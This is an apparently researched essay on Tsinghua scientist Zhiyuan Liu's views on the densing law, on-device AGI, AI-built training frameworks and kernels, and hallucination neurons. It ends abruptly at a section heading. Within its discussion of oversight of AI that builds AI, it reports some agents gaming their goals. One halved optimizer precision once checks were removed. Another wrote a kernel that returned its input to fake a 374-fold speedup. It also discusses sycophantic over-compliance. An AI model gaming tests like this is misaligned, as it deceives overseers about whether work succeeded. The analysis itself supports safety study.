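# Zhiyuan Liu's public views on AGI, its risks and the safety of large models

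## Who Liu is, and how Liu expects general intelligence to arrive

Zhiyuan Liu (刘知远) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a co-founder and chief scientist of ModelBest (面壁智能), a company that builds small language models. Liu works on large models, which are neural networks with very many adjustable numbers, or parameters, that developers train on huge amounts of data and then use for many tasks. Liu is best known for claiming that models need fewer and fewer parameters to reach a given level of ability, whereas much of the field has looked for progress in larger models. From this trend, Liu concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, will run on phones, cars and robots as well as in data centres.

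Liu belongs to Professor Sun Maosong's language-processing group at Tsinghua University. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, a university news item on the group's work, lists Liu as an associate professor. Liu also co-founded ModelBest, which grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory in August 2022. The company publishes its MiniCPM models through OpenBMB, an open-source community that works with Sun's group, so that anyone can download and modify them. In a fourth-anniversary letter to all staff, reproduced in full in 智东西's *李大海、刘知远等联创发全员信* (2026), the founders recall that they too began by pursuing larger parameter counts and only later bet on efficiency. Investors have backed that bet with more than 5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, at a valuation above 20 billion, according to 网易's *杀进机器人赛道，面壁智能怎么打出差异化？* (2026), an interview feature on the NetEase portal. Liu's prediction of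 a world full of capable devices therefore also describes the market that ModelBest wants to sell to.

There are four kinds of public evidence about Liu's views, and some are better guides than others. Interviews and talks give Liu's own words, although journalists select and condense them. Letters that Liu co-signed commit Liu to their content, but the wording isn't Liu's alone, and a letter to staff is meant to rouse its readers. Papers that Liu co-authored are the most careful about facts, but a paper with ten authors is weak evidence of any one author's opinion on matters outside its measurements. Remarks by colleagues at Tsinghua, OpenBMB or ModelBest show only what people around Liu think.

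### How the densing law works

Liu's expectations rest mainly on one measured trend. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, a paper with Liu among its authors, set out to measure how good a language model is for its size. (The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in November 2025, with Liu as one of three corresponding authors.) Their measure is a ratio. Take a model $M$ with $N_M$ parameters, and ask how many parameters a standard reference model would need to score as well as $M$ does. That number is the effective parameter size, $\hat N$, and the capability density is

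$$\rho(M) = \hat N / N_M.$$

A model with 4 billion parameters and a density of 3 performs like a reference model with 12 billion.

Finding $\hat N$ is hard because nobody can train a reference model of every possible size, so Xiao and colleagues estimate it in two steps.

They begin with the relation between size and loss. Loss here measures how improbable a model finds the correct answer to a test question, with the reasoning written out. The team trained six small models, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on the training text of MiniCPM-3-4B, and gave each model between 10 and 60 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter. To these they fitted a power law in the parameter count $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

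$$L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}.$$

The team then related loss to test scores. Models this small mostly guess at random on the tests, so they cannot show how scores rise as loss falls. The team instead used well-trained MiniCPM-3 models, along with versions saved partway through training, and fitted an S-shaped curve that is flat near random guessing, steep in the middle, and flat again near the maximum score. To check the method, they fitted the curve on models below 4 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions.

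The team used both curves in reverse to convert a model's score to a loss and the loss to $\hat N$, holding $D$ at 1 trillion tokens. They did this for 29 open base models (models not yet tuned to follow instructions), including the Llama, Falcon, Phi, Mistral and MiniCPM families. The scores came from MMLU (knowledge), BBH (logic), MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3.

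The law itself is a straight line through the record holders only:

$$\ln \rho_{\max} = At + B,$$

with $t$ in days and $A \approx 0.0073$. The doubling time is $\ln 2 / A$, or about 95 days. (The paper's headline figure of 3.3 months matches the rounded value $A \approx 0.007$.) For the journal version the team extended the count to 51 models released up to April 2025 and, as Tsinghua University reports, found a doubling time of 3.5 months.

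If that pace holds, performance that takes 8 billion parameters today will take 4 billion in three and a half months and 0.5 billion in fourteen. The paper's example is Mistral-7B, released on 27 September 2023, which MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched on 1 February 2024 with about 35% of the parameters. A 95-day doubling time would predict 40% over those 127 days, so the improvement was slightly faster than predicted.

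Other pairs of models show slower progress. In 2024 slides, OpenBMB's Miao Junwei presented an earlier form of the idea, called the "knowledge density law" (知识密度定律), with the example that 2 billion parameters in 2024 could do what GPT-3 had needed 175 billion for in 2020. That is almost ninety times fewer parameters, but over about four years it works out to one halving roughly every seven months. Xiao and colleagues do find slower growth before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Measured on MMLU alone, their slope rises by half afterwards, from 0.0048 to 0.0073, which they attribute to more investment and to better open models that small laboratories could build on.

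The paper attributes the rise in density mostly to more and better training data. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Because the reference curve assumes 1 trillion tokens, a developer who trains a small model on fifteen times as much text raises its density partly by paying more up front. This lowers the user's costs but may not lower the developer's. Pruning or distilling a larger model does not reliably raise density. Of the models made this way that the team checked, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from.

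### How much weight the trend can carry

The tests are the obvious weakness. Xiao and colleagues preferred to take scores from each developer's own technical report, and developers increasingly mix test-like material into the training data. If that practice grew between 2023 and 2025, some of the measured growth in density comes from preparing models for the tests. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They left out instruction-tuned models partly to limit it, and they promise newly built tests, but they did not correct the published slope for it.

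Test saturation is a related problem. The method uses the S-shaped curve to estimate a model's effective size from its score. Near the top, where the curve is flat, a gain of a point or two in score becomes a very large gain in effective size. The paper acknowledges that models will soon do well on the existing tests and that the tests will have to be replaced repeatedly. Densities measured on new tests may not lie on the same line as the old ones.

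The largest reference model has 0.8 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 50 billion tokens, yet the team makes a long extrapolation from it, reading the curve at 1 trillion tokens and at sizes above 10 billion parameters. A wrong value of $a$ would multiply every density by the same factor, which changes $B$ but not the doubling time. A wrong exponent $\alpha$ would change the growth rate, because $\ln \hat N$ scales with $1/\alpha$. The team responds by calling its measure "relative" density and warning in a footnote that the growth rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models. That is fair, but it means that "density has grown fast" is a much safer claim than "density doubles every 3.5 months".

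Parameter count is also a poorer guide to cost than it was in 2024. A reasoning model can improve its answer by writing thousands of extra tokens before it replies, so two models of equal size may differ greatly in cost per answer. "Densing Law of LLMs" anticipated this and suggested a future version of the law that would count computation per answer.

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the company Pine AI, tested the law in another way in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Some facts can't be deduced from anything else a model knows. If a model can infer only that an obscure college was founded between 1500 and 2025, about 500 years are possible, and storing the right one takes about 9 bits. Better training methods do not remove the need for those bits. Li assembled 1,400 factual questions, many about very obscure things, and checked whether newer models answer more of them correctly than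 older models of the same size.

Benjamin and Lawrence, who reran Li's code, report no such improvement across 96 open-weight models. A density that doubled every 3.3 months should have raised scores by 0.0117 a month, but Li's fit gave −0.0010, which is statistically no change. They also found errors elsewhere in the work. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and a scoring rule that contradicted the paper's own text had inflated Li's estimates of how large the closed commercial models are. The trend stayed flat in every variation they tried.

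Li took this as a refutation of the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence disagree, since scores on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval improved at fixed size over the same years, and the law was never about recall of rare facts. They also call the densing paper "very suspect", but they don't explain why, so that remark deserves little weight. Their reading of the law seems right, and it limits what Liu can conclude from the trend. The half-billion-parameter model in the example above might match its 8-billion-parameter predecessor at school mathematics and short programs while storing far fewer facts. That is a real handicap for an offline assistant, unless its makers also store documents on the device for it to consult. It also makes "knowledge density", which the founders still use in the 2026 letter, a poor name for what is increasing.

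Evidence from outside Liu's circle supports the general direction of Liu's claim. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. On a composite index of test scores, the best such model went from 10 points in May 2024 to 4.7 times that in May 2026, doubling every 10.7 months. This does not contradict the densing law's 3.5 months, because the law tracks model size at a constant score, while the index tracks the score on constant hardware. Twice the index score does not mean twice the intelligence, but models did get much better on the same laptop, which is what Liu's argument requires.

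### From smaller models to general intelligence on every device

If the model needed for any given ability keeps shrinking, a phone will eventually be able to do whatever a data centre can do now. Chips are improving too. Xiao and colleagues combine the two effects and calculate that, with computing power per unit of price doubling every 2.1 years, the effective size of the largest model that fits on a chip of fixed price doubles about every 88 days.

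In the August 2026 letter, as reproduced by 智东西, the founders expect the densing law to hold for a good while and the curve to steepen, because models now help to improve models. They foresee a model that eventually equals or exceeds human intelligence in the real world on less than 30 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Every physical device might then run an assistant that perceives, plans and decides without its data ever leaving the device. Their examples are a car that keeps making its own decisions in a tunnel without a signal, cranes and drones that coordinate on a building site, and robots that inspect mines.

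The founders also expect a division of labour. They write that general intelligence will split into superintelligence, cloud intelligence and on-device intelligence, as computing split into supercomputers, the cloud and personal devices. They call on-device intelligence the main battlefield because, they say, the world's devices together have more than ten times the computing power of the cloud.

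That reason is weaker than it sounds, because the computing power of the world's phones and cars is spread across billions of separate machines, idle for much of the day, and nobody can easily pool it for one hard problem. The figure is a decent reason to think that most everyday use of AI could happen on devices, but not that the most capable AI will be there. The founders' own scheme seems to allow for this, since it treats superintelligence as a separate tier.

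Liu's densing law also does not predict when AGI will arrive. It describes how quickly the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability falls once a model has reached that level. If a model with $N$ parameters reaches AGI in a data centre at time $T$, a phone with room for $n$ parameters would reach it about $3.5 \log_2(N/n)$ months later. With a trillion parameters in the data centre and 4 billion on the phone, the delay is about eight halvings, or 28 months. (This assumes that the law holds for every ability AGI requires, and rare knowledge is already an exception.) The law forecasts how general intelligence will spread after $T$, and its accuracy does not depend on whether $T$ is soon or thirty years away.

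### What Liu has said about dates

Liu gives no year for AGI in the densing paper, the July 2026 interview or the founders' letter. All three do contain statements about the future, a few with time frames.

In the December 2024 paper, Xiao and colleagues expect the law to stay valid "for a considerable period". They mention AGI only conditionally, writing that if it arrives, models might do research on their own and increase density even faster. They do not define AGI further. Continued density growth is the only forecast connected with Liu that anybody has begun to check. The journal version added 22 models and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, compared with 3.3 in the first version, so the trend had held up to April 2025. This is a weak test because the same group ran it with the same method.

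In July 2026 Liu spoke to reporters at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where ModelBest had just released its first models for robots. These are Liu's own words, and the most cautious of the three. In the interview on 网易, Liu said that models for embodied AI, which moves a body in the physical world, have not even found their "ChatGPT moment". Liu ranked the parts of intelligence by maturity. Language models work well and now need higher density, perception lacks a few last pieces, and action is still exploratory, with commercial use to follow only once the technology matures. Liu did not define AGI, but spoke of joining perception, thought and action in one closed loop, which is a more demanding standard than doing most intellectual tasks.

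Liu described data as the obstacle. Developers could collect text from the internet, but they have to gather a robot's experience deliberately, from its interactions with the physical world. Density does not help much with this problem. ModelBest's robot-arm model has only 1.5 billion parameters, and the company reports cutting the computation for a decision with 60 past camera frames in memory from 125 trillion operations to 3.3 trillion. Yet Yao Yuan, who leads the company's work on models that combine text, images and sound, told the same reporters that a good demonstration of one task is fairly easy to produce, but that embodied models as a whole still generalise badly.

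Liu gave a timeframe for one prediction, that embodied AI will go "general first, then specialised" (先通后专) over the next three to five years. Liu means that developers will first give a model common sense about the world and then train it for a trade, much as a clever university graduate becomes a good programmer. As an example, Liu pointed to Claude's coding skill, which Anthropic built on a general language model. The predicted period ends between mid-2029 and mid-2031. The prediction concerns the order in which robots acquire their skills, so it could come true without any robot reaching human level.

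The founders' letter followed a month later, in a much bolder tone. It comes closest to defining the goal, as a 30-watt model that matches people in the real world. The founders also tell their staff that together they will paint the picture of general intelligence over the next 5 to 10 years, which would mean by 2031 to 2036. They do not say that the 30-watt model will exist by then, or name anything else that should have happened, so the passage works better as encouragement to employees than as a forecast anyone could check.

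## AI that builds AI, and the role Liu gives to people

ModelBest's founders expect the densing law's curve to steepen because models now help build other models. The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the work of building better AI, which then does more of that work. Liu discussed RSI on 12 June 2026, on a panel at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute.

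The fullest account of Liu's argument is in 每日经济新闻's *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026), a newspaper report on the conference. Liu compared AI to the industrial revolution, in which machines took over repetitive physical labour and eventually made other machines. Liu argued that AI is now taking over repetitive mental labour, so the intelligence revolution will culminate in AI that makes AI. Liu called this an inevitable sign of the technology's advanced stage, but added that human agency (主体性) should remain the outermost driving force, meaning that people continue to set the purposes and make the decisions.

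The first part of this is a prediction, while the second is only a claim about what should happen. In the reported remarks, Liu gives no reason why people would remain the driving force once AI can do everything else, and the analogy doesn't provide one. A lathe that cuts parts for another lathe follows an engineer's drawings and cannot revise them, but much of AI research is itself design work.

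Comments by Luo Fuli, who leads the MiMo model team at Xiaomi, made Liu's position harder to defend. Luo said that the previous generation of models was mainly good at following clear instructions, but the best models have begun to design evaluation metrics and plan experiments. They still trail top researchers mainly in asking valuable questions, and Luo thinks stronger models and better agent systems are closing that gap too. If Luo is right, AI can learn even the work nearest to Liu's outermost layer, and people would keep that work only by choice.

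The other two panellists questioned how feasible the idea is. An Bo of Nanyang Technological University believes in the direction, but said that weak AI can hardly improve itself in a closed environment and depends on feedback from real users. According to 华夏时报's *AI制造AI？* (2026), Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor and founder of the company Shengshu, similarly argued from information theory that an evolving system needs outside information, because it cannot learn new facts about the world by reworking what it already has. Zhu would build a general model with about 60% of the required ability and let agents learn the rest from the real world. Liu seems to agree about feedback, since he credited Anthropic's success to programming, where the company's products keep collecting data from users.

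Safety does not come up in any of the reported replies. The discussion lasted nearly 50 minutes, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026). The press reduced it to a few sentences per speaker, so reporters may have left out a remark about risk. Elsewhere at the conference, the academy's chairman, Huang Tiejun, called self-evolution "feasible but not controllable" in 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026).

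### The "lithography machine" and ForgeTrain

By the time of the panel, ModelBest was already using AI to build parts of its own AI. 钛媒体 recounts the history in *中国人造出了那台“造AI的光刻机”吗？*, an admiring commentary from November 2026. In late 2024 Liu proposed a "lithography machine" for large models, a tool that would produce them with precision similar to that of the machines that print circuits onto chips. In early 2025 the company asked whether AI could build the tool. Li Yuxuan, its chief scientist for "intelligent evolution", pushed for the project but judged that models would not be good enough until 2026. Work on the first system, ForgeTrain, started in March 2026, and in May the company began training MiniCPM models with it.

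*ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Liu as one of three corresponding authors, describes a system in which an AI agent writes training frameworks, the software that runs a model's training across many chips. Developers usually use a general framework, such as Megatron-LM, which is slower because it must support many models and chips. ForgeTrain's agent instead writes a new framework for each pairing of model and chip, starting from an empty folder.

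People supply a trusted framework, a script that runs it, and a configuration file. He and colleagues write that "no human stands inside the loop" that follows. The agent runs the trusted framework once and records its intermediate results, which for the half-billion-parameter MiniCPM4 meant 522 arrays of numbers. It also writes the tests, called gates, that its own framework must pass, and the surrounding software then locks them so the agent can't change them. The new framework must first reproduce every recorded number exactly. One version that did so ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed. The agent may rearrange the calculations to make them faster only after this stage, and only if training goes equally well. A second agent looks for invented measurements and weakened tests.

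The AI-written framework used the chips more efficiently than the trusted one in all seven pairings tested, by 4.7% to 33.2%. On the half-billion-parameter model, the agent's framework overtook Megatron-LM after about ten hours and reached its best speed two to three days later.

There is less evidence that the resulting models are equally good. He and his colleagues trained three small models for longer, and average test scores stayed within one point of the reference. But the billion-parameter model scored 4.3 points lower on the GSM8K mathematics test and 4.7 lower on the BBH reasoning test, and 3.5 higher on a programming test. With only one pair of runs to compare, these differences could be noise or the result of a real flaw. The team has not shown that the method works for larger models, or that anyone can maintain such a framework for years.

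### Kernels, and the public run against DeepSeek

ForgeKernel, the second system, works one level lower. A kernel (算子 in the Chinese reports) is a small program that runs one basic neural network operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Chips calculate much faster than they fetch numbers from memory, so a poor kernel leaves the chip idle. A good one divides the work among thousands of threads and fetches the next batch of numbers while computing on the current one. Experts can spend months on a single important kernel.

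*ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), on which Liu is again a corresponding author, divides this work between two agents. One plans the kernel's structure and reconsiders it when progress stalls, and the other writes the code. In one case the planner had each group of threads process several blocks of data in turn instead of stopping after one. That gained only 0.8%, but it made it possible to load the next block early, which gained a further 6.1%. A finished kernel can then serve as the standard the next run has to beat.

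The public demonstration began on 30 October 2026 and ran for 22.5 hours. Its figures come from 钛媒体's commentary. An agent with one Nvidia B200 chip had to write a faster version of a kernel from FlashMLA, an open library from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The library is for attention, which a model uses to relate each word to the others. The kernel handles "prefill", when the model reads a prompt before answering. The agent had the mathematical definition and the limits of the hardware, but not DeepSeek's code.

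The agent's first correct version of the kernel took 1,834 microseconds. Within four hours the agent had cut this to 593, and at around the seventh hour a structural change made the kernel faster than FlashMLA for the first time. Late in the run the agent found that two streams of data were competing for memory access, and it saved another 2.4% by slowing one of them. After 42 iterations the kernel was nearly 10% faster than FlashMLA, taking 472 microseconds against 518.

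Chen and colleagues do not report this run, but they describe a similar one that makes the result believable. A single agent worked for about 24 hours on a B200 and produced a DeepSeek attention kernel 5.3% faster than FlashMLA, which it could not read or run. A second agent, which could read the first one's code, extended the lead to 15.5% after another day. Both worked on one fixed input size, which is easier than writing a library that has to handle many.

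Across all the tests, the lead over human experts is smaller. The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 10% across 29 test configurations on Nvidia chips. In seven of these, ForgeKernel beat kernels from other AI systems by an average of 39.4%. In the other 22, its average gain over expert libraries was 1.6%, counting only the best run for each configuration. Matching the experts at this speed is still remarkable, and ForgeKernel also held first place on three public leaderboards for Huawei's Ascend chips on 30 October.

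### Which work people have given up

According to 钛媒体, Li Yuxuan judges RSI by the human's place in the process. Li thinks all the work still has to be done, but by someone or something else. Li also considers which steps of development a system takes over, what share of development they make up, and how much the results improve.

| Task | Who does it in ForgeTrain and ForgeKernel |
|---|---|
| Choosing the model, chip or operation to speed up | People |
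| Supplying the standard of correctness | People, through a trusted framework or official tests |
| Writing the tests for a particular model | AI in ForgeTrain |
| Designing, writing and debugging the code | AI |
| Deciding what to try after a failure | AI |
| Accepting or rejecting a change | Automatic tests, with an AI reviewer in ForgeTrain |
| Ending the run | Automatic limits, or a person in ForgeKernel |

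Liu and colleagues found that attention took only 16.6% of the computing time in a training step on their half-billion-parameter model, so making attention 10% faster would shorten the step by about 1.5%. Specialised kernels for several operations together raised the same framework's efficiency by about 6%. These gains make a given model more efficient to train. The agents did not choose the training data, which Liu's group considers the main source of rising density, or decide what the model should be good at.

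"AI making AI" is a fair description of this work, but it isn't yet recursive self-improvement, because the models being trained don't write the next framework. ForgeKernel's planner runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and its coder on Claude Opus 5. ForgeTrain used Claude models for all but one of its frameworks, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 for the other. An American company's AI is therefore helping a Chinese company train smaller models.

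Still, the human share of the work is shrinking quickly. In *JustGoal*, a third paper with Liu as a corresponding author, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) removed the specialised machinery and gave a general agent little more than a target and a few constraints. The agent beat human-maintained libraries on 8 of 10 operations. Three months earlier, *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) had reported that agents working alone produced slower kernels than agents with human help. The results may differ partly because the earlier work required kernels that covered a whole range of input sizes, a kind of task on which Chen and colleagues also found that specialised machinery still helps.

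### Whether setting the purpose is enough for control

Liu's formula puts people at the outermost layer but does not cover the layers inside. Other Chinese scholars use the word 主体性 in a more demanding sense. At a forum in July 2026, the philosopher Tong Shijun said that a decision a person makes differs in nature from one a machine makes entirely on the person's behalf (吕, 2026, *学者论道AI浪潮*). Tong would let AI be an assistant or at most a deputy, but never the master. By that standard, it matters who makes the decisions in the inner layers, even when a person chose the goal.

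The Forge experiments show why. When He and colleagues removed ForgeTrain's tests and other machinery for a 16-billion-parameter model, the agent sped up training by halving the numerical precision of the optimizer, the part that updates the model's parameters. People had set the goal, but the agent pursued it in a way that might have damaged the model, and nothing was in place to check whether it had. In the JustGoal paper, Chen and colleagues cite a cruder case in which a model wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged on the known test sizes, and so appeared to be 374 times faster.

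Even when a system optimises code without cheating, the result can fail on cases outside the standard tests. On an earlier version of the Ascend benchmark, ForgeKernel's programs passed all 1,060 standard cases but failed 55 of 4,240 hidden ones. They were faster than the baseline on average in both sets, but one attention kernel went from 1.5 times as fast as the baseline on the standard cases to about five times slower on the hidden ones.

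In all these examples, an independent check protects people, and the purpose they set does little to protect them without one. ForgeTrain's checks are good because a trusted framework already exists to compare against. No such reference exists for a model more capable than any before it. AI is also taking over more of the checking, since ForgeTrain's agent writes its own gates before the software locks them, and Luo expects models to do more of this work. Whoever writes the test decides in practice what counts as success, which is part of setting the purpose.

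智东西 reports that two American Turing Award winners discussed this kind of risk at the same Beijing conference. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), warned of "perverse instantiation", where a system satisfies the wording of its objective in a way its designers did not intend. The kernel that returned its input is a harmless example. Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer, argued that controlling AI through feedback works poorly, and that developers should write an exact specification and prove mathematically that the program meets it. Such proofs could replace much of the testing of kernels, which have exact definitions, but would help less with a whole model, because nobody can specify good judgement exactly. Diffie also predicted that machine intelligence will run the world by 2050, which is hard to reconcile with Liu's hope that people remain the driving force.

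Speed makes the problem worse. The livestreamed agent finished an iteration about every half hour, which was slow enough for a person to skim each version. According to 钛媒体, Anthropic's daily count of merged code changes rose from 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, or about one every three seconds. It also reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has moved his forecast of fully closed RSI forward from 2028 to 2027. Clark's forecast calls for some caution because his company sells the models in question, but at 30,000 changes a day, people already cannot supervise the process by reading everything it produces. They have to rely on tests, samples and other AI systems, and someone has to decide how far to trust those.

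The panel reports and the Forge papers contain no proposal from Liu for how people should oversee AI that builds AI, or when they should stop it. The papers do set technical limits. ForgeKernel stops when it reaches its target, when it has used up its budget, when further gains are too small to measure, or when a person ends the run. These limits save computing time, but none of them detects whether AI has taken over too much of the work. The JustGoal prompt instructs the agent not to ask questions and to run in a mode that skips requests for permission. That is reasonable for writing a kernel in the isolated environment the prompt also requires, with researchers checking the result afterwards, but it would be a poor arrangement for an agent that could change how the next model is trained.

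## Hallucination, trustworthiness and alignment

In the Forge experiments, Liu's colleagues judged an AI agent by its output, since a kernel either passes its tests or fails. Liu's published work on the safety of large models also focuses on output, mainly false or harmful answers.

### What Liu's papers count as a safety problem

Safety first appears as one of ten open problems of large models listed in *Pre-trained Models*, a 2022 chapter in a textbook that Liu co-edited. The list appears to be the English counterpart of Liu's 大模型十问 ("ten questions about large models"). It opens with theory, architecture and computational efficiency. Controllable generation, which means getting a model's text to meet set conditions, is fifth, and "safety and ethics" is sixth. The writers drew the list from their own research and warn that problems outside it may matter just as much.

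In May 2024, Hu, Li and colleagues published *亦正亦邪大模型* ("Large models, both good and evil"), the introduction to a journal's special issue on large models and safety. Liu is the last of its five signatories. They start from the aim, common among developers, of training models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and they describe safety risks mainly as failures of harmlessness or honesty. They class hate speech, discrimination and leaks of private data as harmful, and falsehood, forgery and fraud as dishonest. They also count unsafe commands and actions that follow directly from a model's output as safety risks. They write that hallucination can produce both harmful and false information.

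The other article, *The Social Opportunities and Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and Sun, 2024), is more specific about the damage and calls false and harmful output "information pollution". Chen wrote the text, and Liu, the corresponding author, helped to plan and revise it. They observe that models get facts wrong especially in specialised fields such as law and medicine, and that users can get them to produce harmful text despite built-in rules. Such text costs almost nothing to produce, so it could badly pollute the internet once people trust it and pass it on. The article names three other challenges (the distribution of social power, ethics and law, and ideological security) but does not list loss of control.

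These texts make a reasonable case that hallucination is a safety problem as well as a quality problem. A patient who follows a dosage the model made up can be harmed even if nobody attacked the model. The case is stronger for agents, because an agent that hallucinates a file name may delete the wrong file. It is weak for everyday errors such as a wrong date in a quiz answer, which is dishonest by Hu and colleagues' definition but endangers nobody.

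Their definition also doesn't distinguish between a model that gets a fact wrong and one that gives a false answer when it could have given the right one. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how far to trust a capable agent, though it hardly matters to a company filtering text.

Hu and colleagues suggest why models produce false answers. In pre-training, a model learns only to predict the next word, so its text is fluent but not necessarily true. Developers then train the model to be helpful. These two goals can conflict, and Hu and colleagues argue that the model may then put helpfulness so far ahead of truth and safety that it flatters the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

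### The search for hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this behaviour inside the network. Liu is the fifth of six authors. The second, Huimin Chen, also wrote the article on information pollution. A neuron here is a small unit in a model's feedforward layers that passes on a single number, its activation.

The team first took general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA collection and asked a model each one ten times. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly every time, or gave a wrong answer every time and never replied that it didn't know. This removed lucky guesses and random slips, and left 1,000 questions of each kind. GPT-4o then marked the words that gave the answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" would not distort the analysis.

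Next they measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output. If $h_t$ is the layer's output at token $t$, and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$ alone, the contribution is

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}.$$

This works better than the raw activation because a neuron can be very active while later weights shrink its effect to almost nothing. But the ratio ignores direction, so two neurons that cancel each other out can both score high.

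Finally, the team trained a simple classifier to recognise hallucinated answers from these contributions. It multiplies each neuron's contribution by a weight and adds up the results, and a penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero. The classifier had to separate the words of wrong answers from the words of right answers and from the filler. (The paper's displayed formula swaps the labels for right and wrong answers, apparently by mistake.) The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

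Between 1 and 35 in every 100,000 neurons are H-Neurons. The table gives the accuracy of the H-Neuron classifier, followed in brackets by the accuracy of a classifier that uses the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap".

| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | Invented things |
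|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

This is good detection from so few neurons, and it carries over to questions very different from those in the training set. Gao and colleagues write that H-Neurons beat random neurons in every setting, but Llama-3.1-8B's H-Neurons did worse than random ones on questions about invented things. Random neurons scored between 56% and 68% on TriviaQA, so signs of a coming error seem to be spread widely through the network.

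### A question about a cat's feathers

Detection shows only a correlation. To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 as the model answered. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them unchanged, and 3 triples their activations.

One of the team's examples concerns a cat's feathers. If a user asks what colour they are, a good answer rejects the premise, because cats have fur. Any current model can state this, so a model that describes the feathers doesn't lack the knowledge. It has accepted the question's assumption and given the kind of answer the question called for. In the team's illustration, a model with altered H-Neurons invents details about the feathers. With "volor pri octacap", the model has no fact to recall, and the right response is to admit that.

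The other tests covered misleading context (a passage with false claims about Marie Curie), a user who challenges a correct answer, and harmful requests such as help making a weapon. In all four tests, models generally complied more as the factor rose. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons carry a general tendency to satisfy the user even when this compromises truth or safety, which they call over-compliance. On this view, a hallucinated answer is a form of compliance, because the user asked for an answer and the model supplied one.

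If that is right, it is the best argument in the group's work for treating hallucination as a safety problem, because weakening one tendency could make models invent fewer facts and give less help with weapons. But the effect is modest. Average compliance rose by about 3 percentage points per unit of scaling in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, so raising the scaling factor from 0 (switched off) to 3 (tripled) adds only about 9 and 7 points respectively.

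### How well over-compliance explains the results

The four tests do not all measure the same fault. In the misleading-context test, a model "complies" by answering from the passage provided, which is often what a user wants. Tripling an activation can push a network into states it never normally reaches, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the curves are also uneven. In Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, sycophancy first rose and then fell as the scaling factor increased.

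The paper's own evidence about the origin of H-Neurons poses a harder problem for the word "compliance". Gao and colleagues applied their classifiers to the base models, before any instruction tuning, and the classifiers still performed well above chance. The H-Neurons' weights had also changed less than most during later training. The team concludes that the tendency arises in pre-training. But a base model has no user to please. It simply continues a text, and a text that mentions a cat's feathers usually goes on as if they existed. Perhaps the neurons carry a tendency to continue from whatever the text assumes, which looks like eagerness to please once the model is a chatbot.

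Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma-3-4B and a medical version of the same model, and could again detect hallucinations. On Gemma-3-4B, their classifier ranked a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one 81% of the time on TriviaQA and 97% on biomedical questions, where guessing would give 50%. On a set of open-domain web questions, it did so only 63% of the time.

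The individual neurons proved less distinctive. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues found in Gemma across three question sets, 19 correlated strongly with neurons the classifier had left out. When neurons are this closely correlated, a classifier of this kind keeps one more or less arbitrarily. It selected partly different neurons when they resampled the data, and it selected no neuron for all three question sets. The number of neurons also depends on the settings. Cavus and colleagues found 9 H-Neurons with TriviaQA, whereas Gao and colleagues' share implies about 35 for the same model. The tiny share therefore measures how few neurons a detector needs, and many more may take part in hallucination.

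Switching the neurons off lowered Gemma's TriviaQA score slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues saw no such drop when they switched off random neurons in the same layers. However, their scoring counted refusals as wrong answers. If suppression makes a model more likely to admit ignorance, as the over-compliance account predicts, the model will refuse some questions it would otherwise have guessed correctly, and its score will fall for that reason alone. The score can't show whether this happened or the model gave more incorrect answers. Gao and colleagues themselves write that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough to control a model, because it also has to remain useful.

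### Feedback training in Liu's group

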